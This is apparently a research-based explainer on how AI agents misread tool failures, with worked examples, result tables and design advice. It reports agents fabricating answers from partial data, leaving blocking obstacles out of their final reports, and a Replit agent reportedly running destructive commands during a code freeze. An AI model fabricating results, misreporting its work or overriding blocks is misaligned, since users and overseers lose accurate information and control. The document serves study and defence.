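The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* hedges this account with words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly", with good reason. The overwriting theory comes from Gupta's own analysis, which he wrote with the help of AI, noting that he had "almost zero knowledge" of how the Windows tool worked. Programmers disputed it in a Hacker News discussion that frontpage reproduces. One pointed out that the agent had tried to move all the files with a single wildcard command, which Windows should refuse if the destination isn't a folder. Another noted that overwriting should have left one file with the new folder's name, but the agent's output showed no such file. According to Microsoft, `move` also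 asks before it overwrites a file, unless a batch script runs it, and the agent may have run it that way. The log Gupta posted is apparently from PowerShell, which has its own `move` command with different rules. Nobody in the discussion established where the files went.

The evidence is better for some parts of the story than for others:

| Claim | Source | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to create the folder, then tried to move the files | Gupta's log | Good, if the log is genuine |
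| The new folder was nowhere to be found | Searches by Gupta and the agent | Good |
| The command to create the folder "likely failed silently" | The model's confession | A guess after the event |
| The files went "to an unknown location" | The model's confession | Possible, but not the same as overwriting |
| Each move overwrote the previous file | Gupta's AI-assisted analysis | Disputed |

The model wrote its confession of "gross incompetence" afterwards, from the conversation so far, most of which Gupta could read for himself. The confession can easily be misread as a first-hand account of what happened. One commenter suggested a test in which a model is given an invented log and asked why it took those steps, and predicted that it would explain things it never did. A confession can still help the user find the right line of the log, which is the actual evidence.

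Whichever explanation is right, the agent moved files to a folder without confirming that the folder existed. The obvious postcondition check was to list the parent folder before moving the files. But the agent wrote several times that it could see only inside its project folder, and the destination was outside it, so it could not inspect the results of its commands. It could have copied the files instead and kept the originals until Gupta had found the copies.

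The AI Incident Database links this case to another from the same month, in which a coding agent from Replit reportedly ran destructive commands during a code freeze (an order not to change the software) and lost a live database. If that report is accurate, the agent disregarded a block. The case would be evidence about misread results only if a log showed that a misleading result had prompted the commands, such as an empty reply that the agent took for missing data.

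### Nine kinds of fault on real files and databases

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) measures how agents respond to failed tool calls. Its test environment has real files, real permissions, working databases and a local web server. The agents were given eight tools and 30 tasks. The minimum number of tool calls needed ranges from two to seven, depending on the task. Each task has a known answer and an alternative route to it. In each test run, a fault occurs the first time the agent makes a particular call.

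The researchers tested two of Meta's older open models (Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B), the reasoning model DeepSeek-V4, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They ran each agent 525 times with a planned fault, for 2,100 runs in total. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared every final answer with the known correct answer and graded it as correct, an honest failure (the agent reported a problem or gave no result) or a fabrication (the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact).

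| Agent | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Fabricated share of stated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 23% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 28% |

In one case of fabrication, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported $32,000 as the total for "all rows", when the true total was $48,750.

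The last column follows from the others, and it matters most to a user who sees only the final answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered from faults almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but its definite answers were about three times as likely to be wrong. When Haiku failed, it disclosed the failure only about half the time.

These rates apply to runs with a planned fault, so they overstate the risk in ordinary use. If one run in 50 had a fault, a fabrication rate of 17.3% would mean about 3.5 fabricated answers per 1,000 runs. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the answers are used for and whether anyone would notice the wrong ones.

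The results also varied by fault. Three of the nine faults are temporary, with a 50% chance that a retry succeeds, and the other six persist.

| Fault | Type | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Persistent | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Persistent | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Persistent | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Temporary | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
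| Network error | Temporary | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Persistent | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | Persistent | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Persistent | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | Temporary | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial data caused the most fabrication in every agent, and the 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the effect. In 84 of the 324 partial-data runs, the fault occurred but did not change the data, for instance because the result had only one row to begin with. In another 17, the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault. That left 223 runs with incomplete data. If all of the roughly 124 fabrications occurred in those runs, the rate there was about 56%.

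Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. Their figures support this mainly because of one fault, partial data. Fabrication rates for the other eight faults range from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower range than the 5.5% to 25.9% across the four agents. Fault type explains about 6% of the variation in fabrication between runs and the model about 4%, so most of the variation depends on something else, such as the task.

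After a permission denial, the agents mostly reported honestly that they had failed. But when they did give a definite answer, it was fabricated about 70% of the time. Correct answers were scarce partly because the researchers stopped the agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. The test counts changing the permissions as a recovery, although on a company's server it might mean getting around a deliberate block.

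### Half the data can be worse than none

Different faults affect different tools, so comparing fabrication rates across faults doesn't prove that the content of the result causes the fabrication. The researchers therefore kept the task, the tool and the timing of the fault the same and changed only what the tool returned. They ran each of 27 tasks three times with each of the four agents, for 324 runs per kind of result.

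| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misleading part of the data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| An explicit denial | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

When agents were told explicitly that the data were unavailable, instead of being given partial data, fabrications fell by about 19 percentage points, correct answers rose by nearly as much, and the share of honest failures hardly changed. The explicit denial seems to have helped mainly by prompting agents to take the alternative route, which they had no reason to look for when the first result seemed good. The fabrication rate fell from 25% to 0% for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B.

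Kaynar and colleagues call the mechanism "silent ingestion", in which an agent immediately accepts faulty data and builds its answer on them. They contrast this with the idea that agents make things up under pressure after many failed attempts. Agents that repeated a visibly failing call at least three times fabricated in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that repeated it once or not at all. This comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because calls that return partial data never visibly fail and so always fall into the second group. A more direct count covers the 609 runs with a partial-data or malformed-output fault, including 84 in which the fault changed nothing. The agent repeated the call at most once in 554 of these runs, and 27.8% of those 554 ended in fabrication. Too few agents repeated the call more than once to show whether doing so would have helped.

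### What reasoning, instructions and a monitor can fix

When the researchers removed the agents' reasoning step before acting, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, with increases for every model and every fault. On partial data, it rose from 38% to 52%. The share of correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, so the share of tasks on which agents admitted failure must have fallen by about eight percentage points.

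A short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7%. It worked well after permission denials (from 15% to 6%) but not on partial data (from 38% to 40%), because an agent that mistakes part of a sales table for the whole table hasn't detected any missing data to report.

The researchers also gave each agent a monitor, the more capable model Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error has appeared, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent advice up to five times. It also applies four checks to the final answer, the first three of them in ordinary code:

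1. If none of the main values in the answer appears in any tool result, the monitor objects.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. If the answer is a sum, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent received. This happens before the first check can reject a correct total merely because no tool returned that number.
4. A language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

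After an objection, the agent can revise its answer once. An earlier version only asked a language model whether the answer was fabricated. It worked badly. Of its 118 objections, 39 were to correct answers and 46 were to wrong ones.

| | No monitor | Monitor without the fourth check | Full monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
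| Fabricated, partial data only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

Across 2,100 runs, the full monitor prevented about 136 fabrications. Both Llama agents' rates of correct answers rose by roughly 20 points, though some of this gain may reflect advice from a stronger model. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. Some of that loss may be fixable, because the recalculation code interpreted some tasks incorrectly and rejected good answers. The monitor also added an average of 6.4 model calls per run to the agent's own 11 steps.

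The monitor helps least with partial data, the most harmful fault. It starts reviewing steps only after an error, and it never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. Its arithmetic check doesn't catch the sales mistake either, because adding up the half of the rows that the agent received gives $32,000 again. Catching the mistake requires information from outside the result, such as a separate query that counts the rows in the table.

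### Wrong values that agents pass on

Partial data are at least real data. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, tested what agents do with values that are simply wrong. Their benchmark has 327 tasks in a simulated retail business and a library of 1,665 tools. An agent has to search the library and chain at least five tool calls, using the result of one as the input to another. In some runs, the researchers replace tools that the agent needs with substitutes of three kinds:

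- a tool that returns an explicit error, such as "endpoint unavailable";
- a tool that returns a wrong value without any warning;
- a tool that does a related but different job.

At least one working route to the answer always remains. When only one was left, silent wrong values reduced accuracy more than either of the other substitutes in every model compared. The researchers also ran a mixture of all three substitutes and tracked what four of the models did next. The agents never used an error message as input to a later tool call, but they used a silent wrong value this way in 42.2% of cases. That rate was 55.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B.

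Some of these values should have been easy to reject. In the paper's example, a tool that looks up a refund's status returns "tuna". Checking the result against a list of valid statuses would catch that error, but not a false "refunded". The agents were much better at avoiding tools that did a different job, which made up at most 3% of the substitutes they called. They apparently read tool descriptions more critically than tool results.

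Even when a failed call returned an explicit error, agents sometimes went on to search for tools that could use the missing output, as if the call had provided it. Telling agents to keep exploring when they were about to stop with a wrong answer raised accuracy by less than five points for most models.

The models ended their failed runs in characteristic ways. These figures are for the ordinary tasks, without substitute tools:

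| Model | Most common ending | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Said it could not find the answer | 77.3% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Kept searching without reaching an answer | 90.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gave a wrong value as the answer | 58.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Gave a wrong value as the answer | 81.7% |

GPT-5.4 often passed bad values to later tool calls but usually admitted at the end of the task that it had no answer. An honest final report therefore doesn't show that an agent read its tool results correctly. If one of the later calls had issued a refund, the admission would have come too late to stop it.

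The DeepSeek result looks worse than in the other study, where DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in about 17% of its failed runs, but the Flash model is a different version, and Liu and colleagues told the agents that every task had a solution. An agent that believes this has less reason to report that it found none. A model's tendency to fabricate therefore depends partly on its instructions, and a rate from one test may not hold in another.

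### Results that are incomplete before the agent reads them

In both experiments, the researchers introduced the faults themselves. Singh and colleagues instead found 91 silent failures already present in ToolUniverse's biological databases, 77 of which arose before the agent had read anything.

Several laboratories may submit their own judgement of whether a genetic variant causes disease to ClinVar, a database of variants, and ClinVar's interface marks which submissions count towards the overall classification. The wrapper drops that mark, so the agent receives all the submissions but can't tell which ones counted. The website of AMPSphere, a database of antimicrobial peptides, shows predictions of how likely each peptide is to kill microbes or damage blood cells. Its programming interface leaves those predictions out, so an agent that relies on it will not learn that they exist.

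Of the other 14 failures, three had no clear origin and some were limitations of the databases themselves, so only a few were certainly the agent's misreadings. One clear misreading involved ChIP-Atlas, which scores regions of DNA using the formula

*score = −10 × log₁₀(Q)*

where *Q* is a measure of statistical significance, and smaller values mean stronger evidence. A score of 50 corresponds to *Q* = 0.00001, and a score of 100 to *Q* = 0.0000000001. The agent treated the score as a general measure of confidence. A reader who took it for a percentage would see 50 as a coin toss, when it is strong evidence.

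The agent ran on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, and most tests used one tool at a time. It generally told the user about obvious failures, such as a refused login, but often didn't mention that a wrapper might have cut results short. This fits the fault-injection results and makes the partial-data figures more worrying, because an interface that returns only the first page of its records misleads an agent whenever the full answer is longer than a page, even without a crash or attack.

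### Would a second agent notice?

One apparent remedy is to have several agents check each other's work. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied debates in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other subjects. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had gone beyond one round.

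Agents failed to recover from an error or use a correction in 94.9% of those 3,211 failed debates. The researchers also found errors in 91.2% of the 500 successful debates they used for comparison. Mistakes in using tools or evidence were about equally common in both groups (39% of successes and 38% of failures). The largest difference was in how often the agents stuck to a wrong view of the question, which happened in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones.

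Agreement among agents was often a poor guide to whether they were right. In about 61% of debates on six of the question sets, the majority started out wrong, and it corrected itself in only about a third of those cases. Agents that had agreed too early were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a later tool result as agents in comparable debates, though Pitre and colleagues note that this doesn't prove causation. Agents also became more confident when they were wrong.

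Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents look up source material cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. If every agent receives the same half of a sales table, seven agents can arrive at $32,000 as easily as one can, so a reviewer needs separate access to the data. The study did not test this example or cover agents that work mainly through files and tools. Its agents were open-weight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and they mostly exchanged arguments.

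### Misreading an obstacle or leaving it out of the report

In most of the cases so far, the agent failed to notice that something was wrong, but an agent can also recognize an obstacle and not mention it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI added instructions to its coding agent, Codex, that substantially reduce these omissions.

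Suppose a manager asks for a summary of the year's sales from 12 monthly files, and the March file is missing. One agent asks for all the files, receives 11 without a warning and doesn't count them. Another asks for the March file, gets "file not found" and summarises the other 11 months without saying so. The manager receives the same misleading summary from both, and it is a false pass either way. But the two agents need different repairs, and a developer can look for clues to which kind of mistake it was:

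| | The agent missed the gap | The agent saw it and left it out |
|---|---|---|
| The log | May contain no error | Contains "file not found" |
| The agent's next steps | Carries on as planned | May look for another copy or work around the gap |
| An instruction to report problems | Probably little effect | Probably a large effect |
| Most useful repair | A count of the files, or a clearer tool result | A comparison of the errors in the log with the final report |

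An error in the log doesn't prove that the agent noticed it, so the agent's next steps are better evidence. Asking the agent afterwards is less useful because it can reread the log and claim to remember an error it had overlooked. Gemini's confession has the same problem.

How much an added instruction helps is a reasonable clue to whether an agent had noticed the problem. In the results from Kaynar and colleagues, telling agents to be honest more than halved fabrication after permission denials, which they could hardly have missed, but had no effect when the data was partial. OpenAI's added instructions worked well, so its models had probably noticed many of the obstacles they left out, though the instructions may instead have made them read more carefully.

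Omissions of this kind are easier to catch in one respect, because the error is already in the log. A program can list every failed call and check whether the report mentions it. This would needlessly flag some errors that the agent had since overcome. It also depends on tools marking their failures, and Mehan's audit of MCP servers found that they don't always do so.

### How far the results reach to stronger models

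GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are much newer than the agents in the experiments and probably fabricate at different rates. The strongest agent in the fault-injection study, DeepSeek-V4, fabricated about a fifth as often as the weakest. In *PlanBench-XL*, accuracy on the ordinary tasks ranged from 0% for the smallest models to 77% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. But ability at the task and honesty about failure don't always go together, as Claude Haiku 4.5 shows. OpenAI's two tests show that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor at reporting obstacles.

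Partial data are likely to remain the hardest case. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of runs with partial data, about five times its overall rate. A better model will notice more clues, such as a yearly total that includes no sales after June, but there is no clue when a tool returns half the rows and the missing half would have looked much the same. The agent then has to check results that look fine, which takes extra calls and is usually unnecessary. Even a very capable agent might skip that check to save time, particularly if its training rewarded finishing quickly.

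Kaynar and colleagues have released their test environment, so developers can repeat the comparison of partial data, empty results and denials on current models. For agents that will handle money or medical records, the partial-data runs are the most useful to do first, because an honesty instruction did not help in those runs and the monitor helped only a little.

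## Denials and completed actions misread as reasons to try again

An agent that treats half a sales table as the whole table mistakes a failure for a success. The reverse mistake, a false block, can lead an agent to repeat an action that has already succeeded, which causes harm when the retry also succeeds. An agent can also mistake a final denial for a temporary fault and keep sending a request that the service will never allow. It may then waste time or invent the result it couldn't get.

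### Why a timeout doesn't mean failure

A timeout shows only that the client, the program that sent a request, stopped waiting for a reply. *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* (Leach) lists three possible causes: the client failed to connect, the connection broke while the server was working, or the server finished the job but lost the connection before it could reply. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) adds a harder case, in which the request is still in progress and takes effect after the client has given up. The client sees the same timeout in all four cases, but only some of them call for a retry. The message doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart, so reading it more carefully doesn't help.

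If an agent retries an $80 charge that went through without a confirmation, the customer pays $160. Suppose a company has 100 payments that timed out. Of these, 40 requests never arrived, 50 charges went through without a confirmation, and 10 are still in progress and will go through later. If every retry reaches the service, the outcome depends on the agent's rule:

| Rule after a timeout | Not charged | Charged once | Charged twice |
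|---|---|---|---|
| Never retry | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Always retry | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Look for the charge, retry if it isn't there | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Retry with the same idempotency key | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Never retrying guarantees at most one charge, and always retrying guarantees at least one. AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* describes both as fairly simple and charging exactly once as harder. For card payments through a service that can't detect repeats, AWS recommends the "at most once" rule with retries switched off, which leaves somebody to follow up the 40 unpaid orders.

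An idempotency key is an identifier that the client makes up for one operation and sends with every attempt at it:

```
charge $80, key "order-4817"   ->  timeout
charge $80, key "order-4817"   ->  result of the first charge
```

If the first request never arrived, the key is new to the server, which charges the customer as usual. If the charge has already gone through, the server matches the key to the stored result and returns that result without charging again.

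Idempotency keys don't prevent every duplicate charge. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* explains that Stripe keeps keys for at least 24 hours and may then delete them, after which a retry with the old key can cause a second charge. A retry with a new key can cause one at any time. If the outcome is still unknown after 24 hours, the client should stop retrying and check whether the original charge went through.

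Stripe's server errors are also easy to misread. A reply with status 500 leaves the outcome unknown, because the operation may have had effects despite the error. Stripe stores that reply and returns it whenever the client retries with the same idempotency key. Its engineers may later repair the operation and create the missing charge, but the stored error stays the same. An agent that gets the error five times therefore knows no more than it did after the first, and would be wrong to conclude that five attempts had failed.

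### Checking before a retry

The table's third rule is a postcondition check. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tests a wrapper that applies it automatically. After an ambiguous result, the wrapper waits briefly, then checks the system's state and repeats the call only if the intended effect is missing. The check can also return "unknown". It examines details, so an invoice row with the wrong amount doesn't count as done. Each call also carries an idempotency key.

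The experiment used a small Google model, Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated office tasks. One was to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The comparison agents had instructions to retry failed calls directly, without checking or using keys. Each combination of task, method and fault level had 25 runs, 300 in total.

| Task and fault level | Duplicates, direct retry | Duplicates, wrapper | Success, direct retry | Success, wrapper |
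|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Customer, high | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Invoice, low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Invoice, medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Invoice, high | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

A correct final state doesn't mean that a run avoided repeating actions. In the invoice results, 96% of runs with direct retries at the high fault level ended with the right records, but 76% had repeated an action.

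The paper describes the reduction in duplicates as significant in every setting, but two of the six comparisons narrowly miss the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.0502 and 0.0622). The comparison also favored the wrapper, because the other agents were told to retry blindly. The results therefore show that the wrapper can prevent blind retries, but not how often an agent would make them without being told to.

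In a separate run of the customer task, a version that checked but never retried succeeded 80% of the time and produced duplicates 20% of the time, compared with 72% and 28% for checking and then retrying. The difference is too small to show that retries do harm, but most of the benefit seems to come from the check.

The paper doesn't measure how much time or how many tokens checking takes, but Li's larger experiment gives a rough idea. It covers 25,930 runs in six simulated services, including billing, email and software deployment. When software under the model silently retried every timeout and server error, the agents used an average of 6.6 tool calls and 10,800 tokens per run. When the models saw the errors and decided how to respond, they used 8.7 calls and 15,500 tokens, and took about a minute longer in simulated time, but the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once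 rose from 50% to 72%. Adding an automatic check like the one in *Verified Tool Calls* made almost no difference to the resources used or the results, because the stronger models already checked.

### When a check comes too early

The 10 double charges under the table's third rule come from requests that were still in progress at the time of the check. Li found that the six strongest models in the experiment, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs when it had gone through and only the confirmation was lost, but in 56% when it was still in progress. When the network delivered a single request twice, the duplication rate was 74%. Double delivery produces no error, so only a key sent with the first attempt can prevent the duplicate.

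Li also proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose a request without a key times out, and it either never takes effect or takes effect after a delay *δ*. An agent that always completes the task within time *T* in the first case must resend the request before *T* has passed. If *δ* is longer than *T*, every check before the agent resends gives the same answer in both cases, so the agent also resends in the second case and the action happens twice.

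Waiting before the check works if the longest possible delay is short and known. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave 99% exactly-once success. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a one-hour wait gave 84%, and runs took an average of 50 simulated minutes. When every action accepted a key and a wrapper attached it, the success rate was 94% and runs took a minute and a half.

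An unreliable check can lead agents to duplicate more actions than having no check at all. The agents duplicated about 30% of actions that they could look up but that had no key, and only 13% of those they had no way to look up. Without a lookup, the stronger models usually asked the human operator, who in this simulation always knew the truth. GPT-6 Sol also asked the operator less often after a delayed request when it had a wrapper that was supposed to verify before any repeat, and its duplicate rate in those cases rose from 50% to 71%.

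In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so users would rarely learn about the duplicate from it. Duplicates may also be more common in ordinary use, because every task in the main experiment ended with a request to do each action exactly once. On faults that a check could resolve, removing that sentence raised the duplicate rate from 29% to 51% for the weaker models and from 4% to 7% for the stronger ones.

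Offering a key on every action reduced duplicates from 28% to 4%, and none of the 432 delayed requests that an agent repeated with its original key led to a duplicate. The remaining problems came mostly from agents that sent the first request without a key. A few other agents made up a new key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, which kept the retry from being recognized as a repeat.

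A key's label can lead an agent to choose the wrong key, even when the agent has just read the rule for choosing one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a timed-out request, its original key and a full explanation of how keys work. Luna retried with the right key in all 40 trials. When the prompt also listed an invalid key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the right key in only 10 trials, used the invalid one in 11, and left the task unfinished in 19. When the prompt called the same invalid key an "Alternative key string", Luna used the right key in 39 trials. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time. The experiment covers only four simulated software tasks.

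### The same error in different places

After a denial, the difficulty is not missing information, because the error usually makes clear that access is forbidden. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested whether models respond differently when the same error appears in a different part of the conversation. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of error, each with its own correct response:

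- After a temporary fault, such as a busy server, the model should repeat the call.
- After a fixable mistake, such as an empty field, it should correct the call.
- After a denial, it should stop and tell the user.

In the first study, the error either stayed in the tool result or moved to a note in the user's message, with the failed call removed from the history. Either version could include a sentence of guidance, such as advice to retry. The tools only looked up information, so repeating a call did no harm. Each figure below is the share of 60 conversations in which the model's next action was correct.

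| Model and correct action | Error in tool result | Same, with guidance | Note to the model, with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: repeat | 0% | 8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B: correct the call | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B: stop | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: repeat | 98% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: correct the call | 98% | 93% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: stop | 2% | 10% | 0% |

Qwen3-8B had a perfect score for stopping, but without guidance it stopped after almost every error. Llama-3.1-8B called the tool again after almost every error, including denials, so neither model was distinguishing denials from temporary faults. Because the guidance gives the right answer, the last two columns measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can make that distinction. Moving the error without adding guidance also reduced stopping after denials, to 60% for Qwen3-8B and 30% for Qwen2.5-7B,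 another small model.

Whether the Llama models stopped after a denial depended on how the conversation was structured. When a note meant to help models recover replaced the failed call, Llama-3.1-8B stopped in 0 of 60 conversations, even with the instruction "Do not call any tool again". It stopped in 59 of 60 when the researchers kept the failed call in the history and added a new user message after it. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of denials in the original format, 2% when the note replaced the failed call, and 100% when the note followed the call in a new message.

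Woo and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the failed call and putting the note in a new user message. On average, this beat the earlier version by 3.9 percentage points for the smaller models and 5.3 for the larger ones. Almost all of that gain came from the Llama models, and Qwen2.5-7B did slightly worse. On errors inserted into real coding sessions, the recommended version was correct roughly 34 percentage points more often than the original format, but the size of that gain is uncertain because there were only six sessions.

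### Benchmarks and a forbidden data service

In practice, software has to recognise an error before it can add the right note. The researchers built a program that classifies errors by their wording and tested it on two public benchmarks. On ToolMaze, where success can mean persisting through a temporary fault or stopping at a permanent one, the program raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger ones. It did this even though it gave correct guidance for only 30% of the errors and none for 66%. It misclassified the other 4%, which were permanent errors, as temporary. A program given the exact kind of every fault scored another 17 to 19 points higher.

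The notes had no measurable effect on the other benchmark, Loud/Quiet. Its 24 tasks run over several turns and are scored by how closely the final state matches the correct one. With the notes, scores fell 1.1 points for the smaller models and rose 0.5 for the larger ones. The program with perfect knowledge of the faults did no better, so poor recognition can't be the whole explanation. The agents already scored nearly 80% after explicit errors, and one better decision may not change the final state of a long task.

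The clearest example of a misread denial comes from a small coding test. The agent, Qwen Code, had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run some tests. In one condition, the service always returned "403" with a message that the agent needed an access token. Each of two models attempted six tasks.

| | Qwen3-8B, no note | Qwen3-32B, no note | Both models, with note |
|---|---|---|---|
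| Reported the access problem | 67% | 50% | 12 of 12 runs |
| Average requests to the service | 7.7 | 3.8 | 1 |
| Wrote a result file | 33% | 50% | None |

The agent never received any data, so it invented the contents of every result file. The 67% and 50% are also too high, because the researchers counted reports by searching for keywords. When they read the seven messages that counted, they found that one claimed the tests had passed, one only listed possible causes, and two came from runs that had left an invented file behind.

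Six tasks per model are too few for precise rates, but the drop from several requests to one in every run is unlikely to be due to chance. The test doesn't show that the models had learned to recognise denials, because the note told them that retrying wouldn't help and that they should tell the user. The note helped less consistently when the service failed only twice and then recovered. Qwen3-32B passed the tests in all six runs with the note and in three without it, while Qwen3-8B passed in two with it and three without.

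The same notes would be dangerous for payments. For many tools, the program labels timeouts and "Internal Server Error" as temporary, with a note that retrying "is expected to succeed". Stripe treats the outcome as unknown in both cases. An agent that followed this advice without an idempotency key could charge the customer twice. Woo and colleagues say that such advice should apply only to calls that are safe to repeat, but their program cannot check which calls those are.

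### Stopping too soon

An agent that never retries won't charge anyone twice, but it will abandon many tasks it could have finished. In the first study by Woo and colleagues, five of the six original models repeated a call after at most 37% of temporary faults when the error stayed in the tool result. *ComplexMCP* (2026) calls this tendency to give up after a temporary fault "Strategic Defeatism".

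Each failed retry makes the next one less likely to work. Suppose 80% of a service's errors are temporary and a retry then works half the time, the rate Kaynar and colleagues used for temporary faults. The other 20% are permanent, so the first retry has a 40% chance of working. If it fails, the fault is more likely to be permanent, and the chance drops to 33% for the second retry, 25% for the third, 17% for the fourth and 10% for the fifth. Three retries would recover 70% of the failed tasks, and two more would add less than eight percentage points. Three retries are clearly worthwhile for a lookup that costs a fraction of a cent. After an explicit denial, even the first retry has almost no chance of working unless somebody changes the permissions.

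Agents don't necessarily weigh the evidence in this way. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that had stopped returning relevant results. After judging five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered in at most 7% of cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and chose to answer only one. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was right on 114. Left to itself, it had used up its budget on more searches without giving answers that it already had.

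Making agents less willing to stop also has a downside, though it can be small. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tested a rule that requires evidence before an agent may finish. Premature stops fell from 40 of 66 runs to none, while the average run took about one more decision, used 4,653 more tokens and cost about a quarter of a cent more. That is a small increase for a task worth finishing, but the synthetic tests don't show what happens when the extra step is a second payment. A developer can safely encourage persistence for lookups and for actions with a stable key. If an agent making a payment without a stable key stops and reports that the outcome is unknown, the order may stay unpaid, but a person can still find out whether the money moved before trying again.

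## Designing signals that machines and language models can act on

An agent whose payment has failed needs to know whether the money moved and whether a retry could help. Tools rarely return either fact in a form that ordinary software can use. They usually return a failure flag and a sentence about the cause, and the agent has to work out the rest.

### The error flag in MCP

Suppose a shop's agent asks for an $800 refund, and the shop requires a manager's approval for anything above $500. Under the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the refund tool could send this reply (shortened):

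```json
{
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "Refund not allowed." }],
    "isError": true
  }
}
```

The type is "complete" because the server has finished handling the call. A program that doesn't read the text can detect the problem only from `isError`. If the agent had misspelled the tool's name, the server would have sent a protocol error, which has a numeric code but no `result`:

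```json
{
  "error": { "code": -32602, "message": "Unknown tool: refnd" }
}
```

The program around the model may pass a protocol error to the model, but the model is less likely to recover from it than from a tool error like the refused refund.

When a result omits a status field, the defaults favour success. A result without `isError` counts as successful, according to the documentation of LLDB, a debugger with its own MCP code. Model Context Protocol (2026) requires that a result without `resultType` count as "complete" so that newer clients can work with older servers. A program that reads only `isError` will therefore record a false pass if a tool catches its own error and returns "Could not reach the bank" as ordinary text.

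The Model Context Protocol (MCP) TypeScript library prevents some of these mistakes. If a tool doesn't catch an exception, the library sets the flag and copies the exception's message into the text. The library's guide tells programmers to put recovery hints in that text too, because the model has only that text to work from.

Older versions of the Model Context Protocol listed "invalid arguments" under protocol errors and "invalid input data" under tool errors, so it was unclear which kind to send, and a model might or might not receive the reason a tool had rejected a date. The proposal that changed this rule gives the example of the coding agent Cursor, which typically filled in 2024 as the year when a user gave only a day and month. It then sent the same rejected request three times without receiving the reason for the rejection. All such validation failures now count as tool errors.

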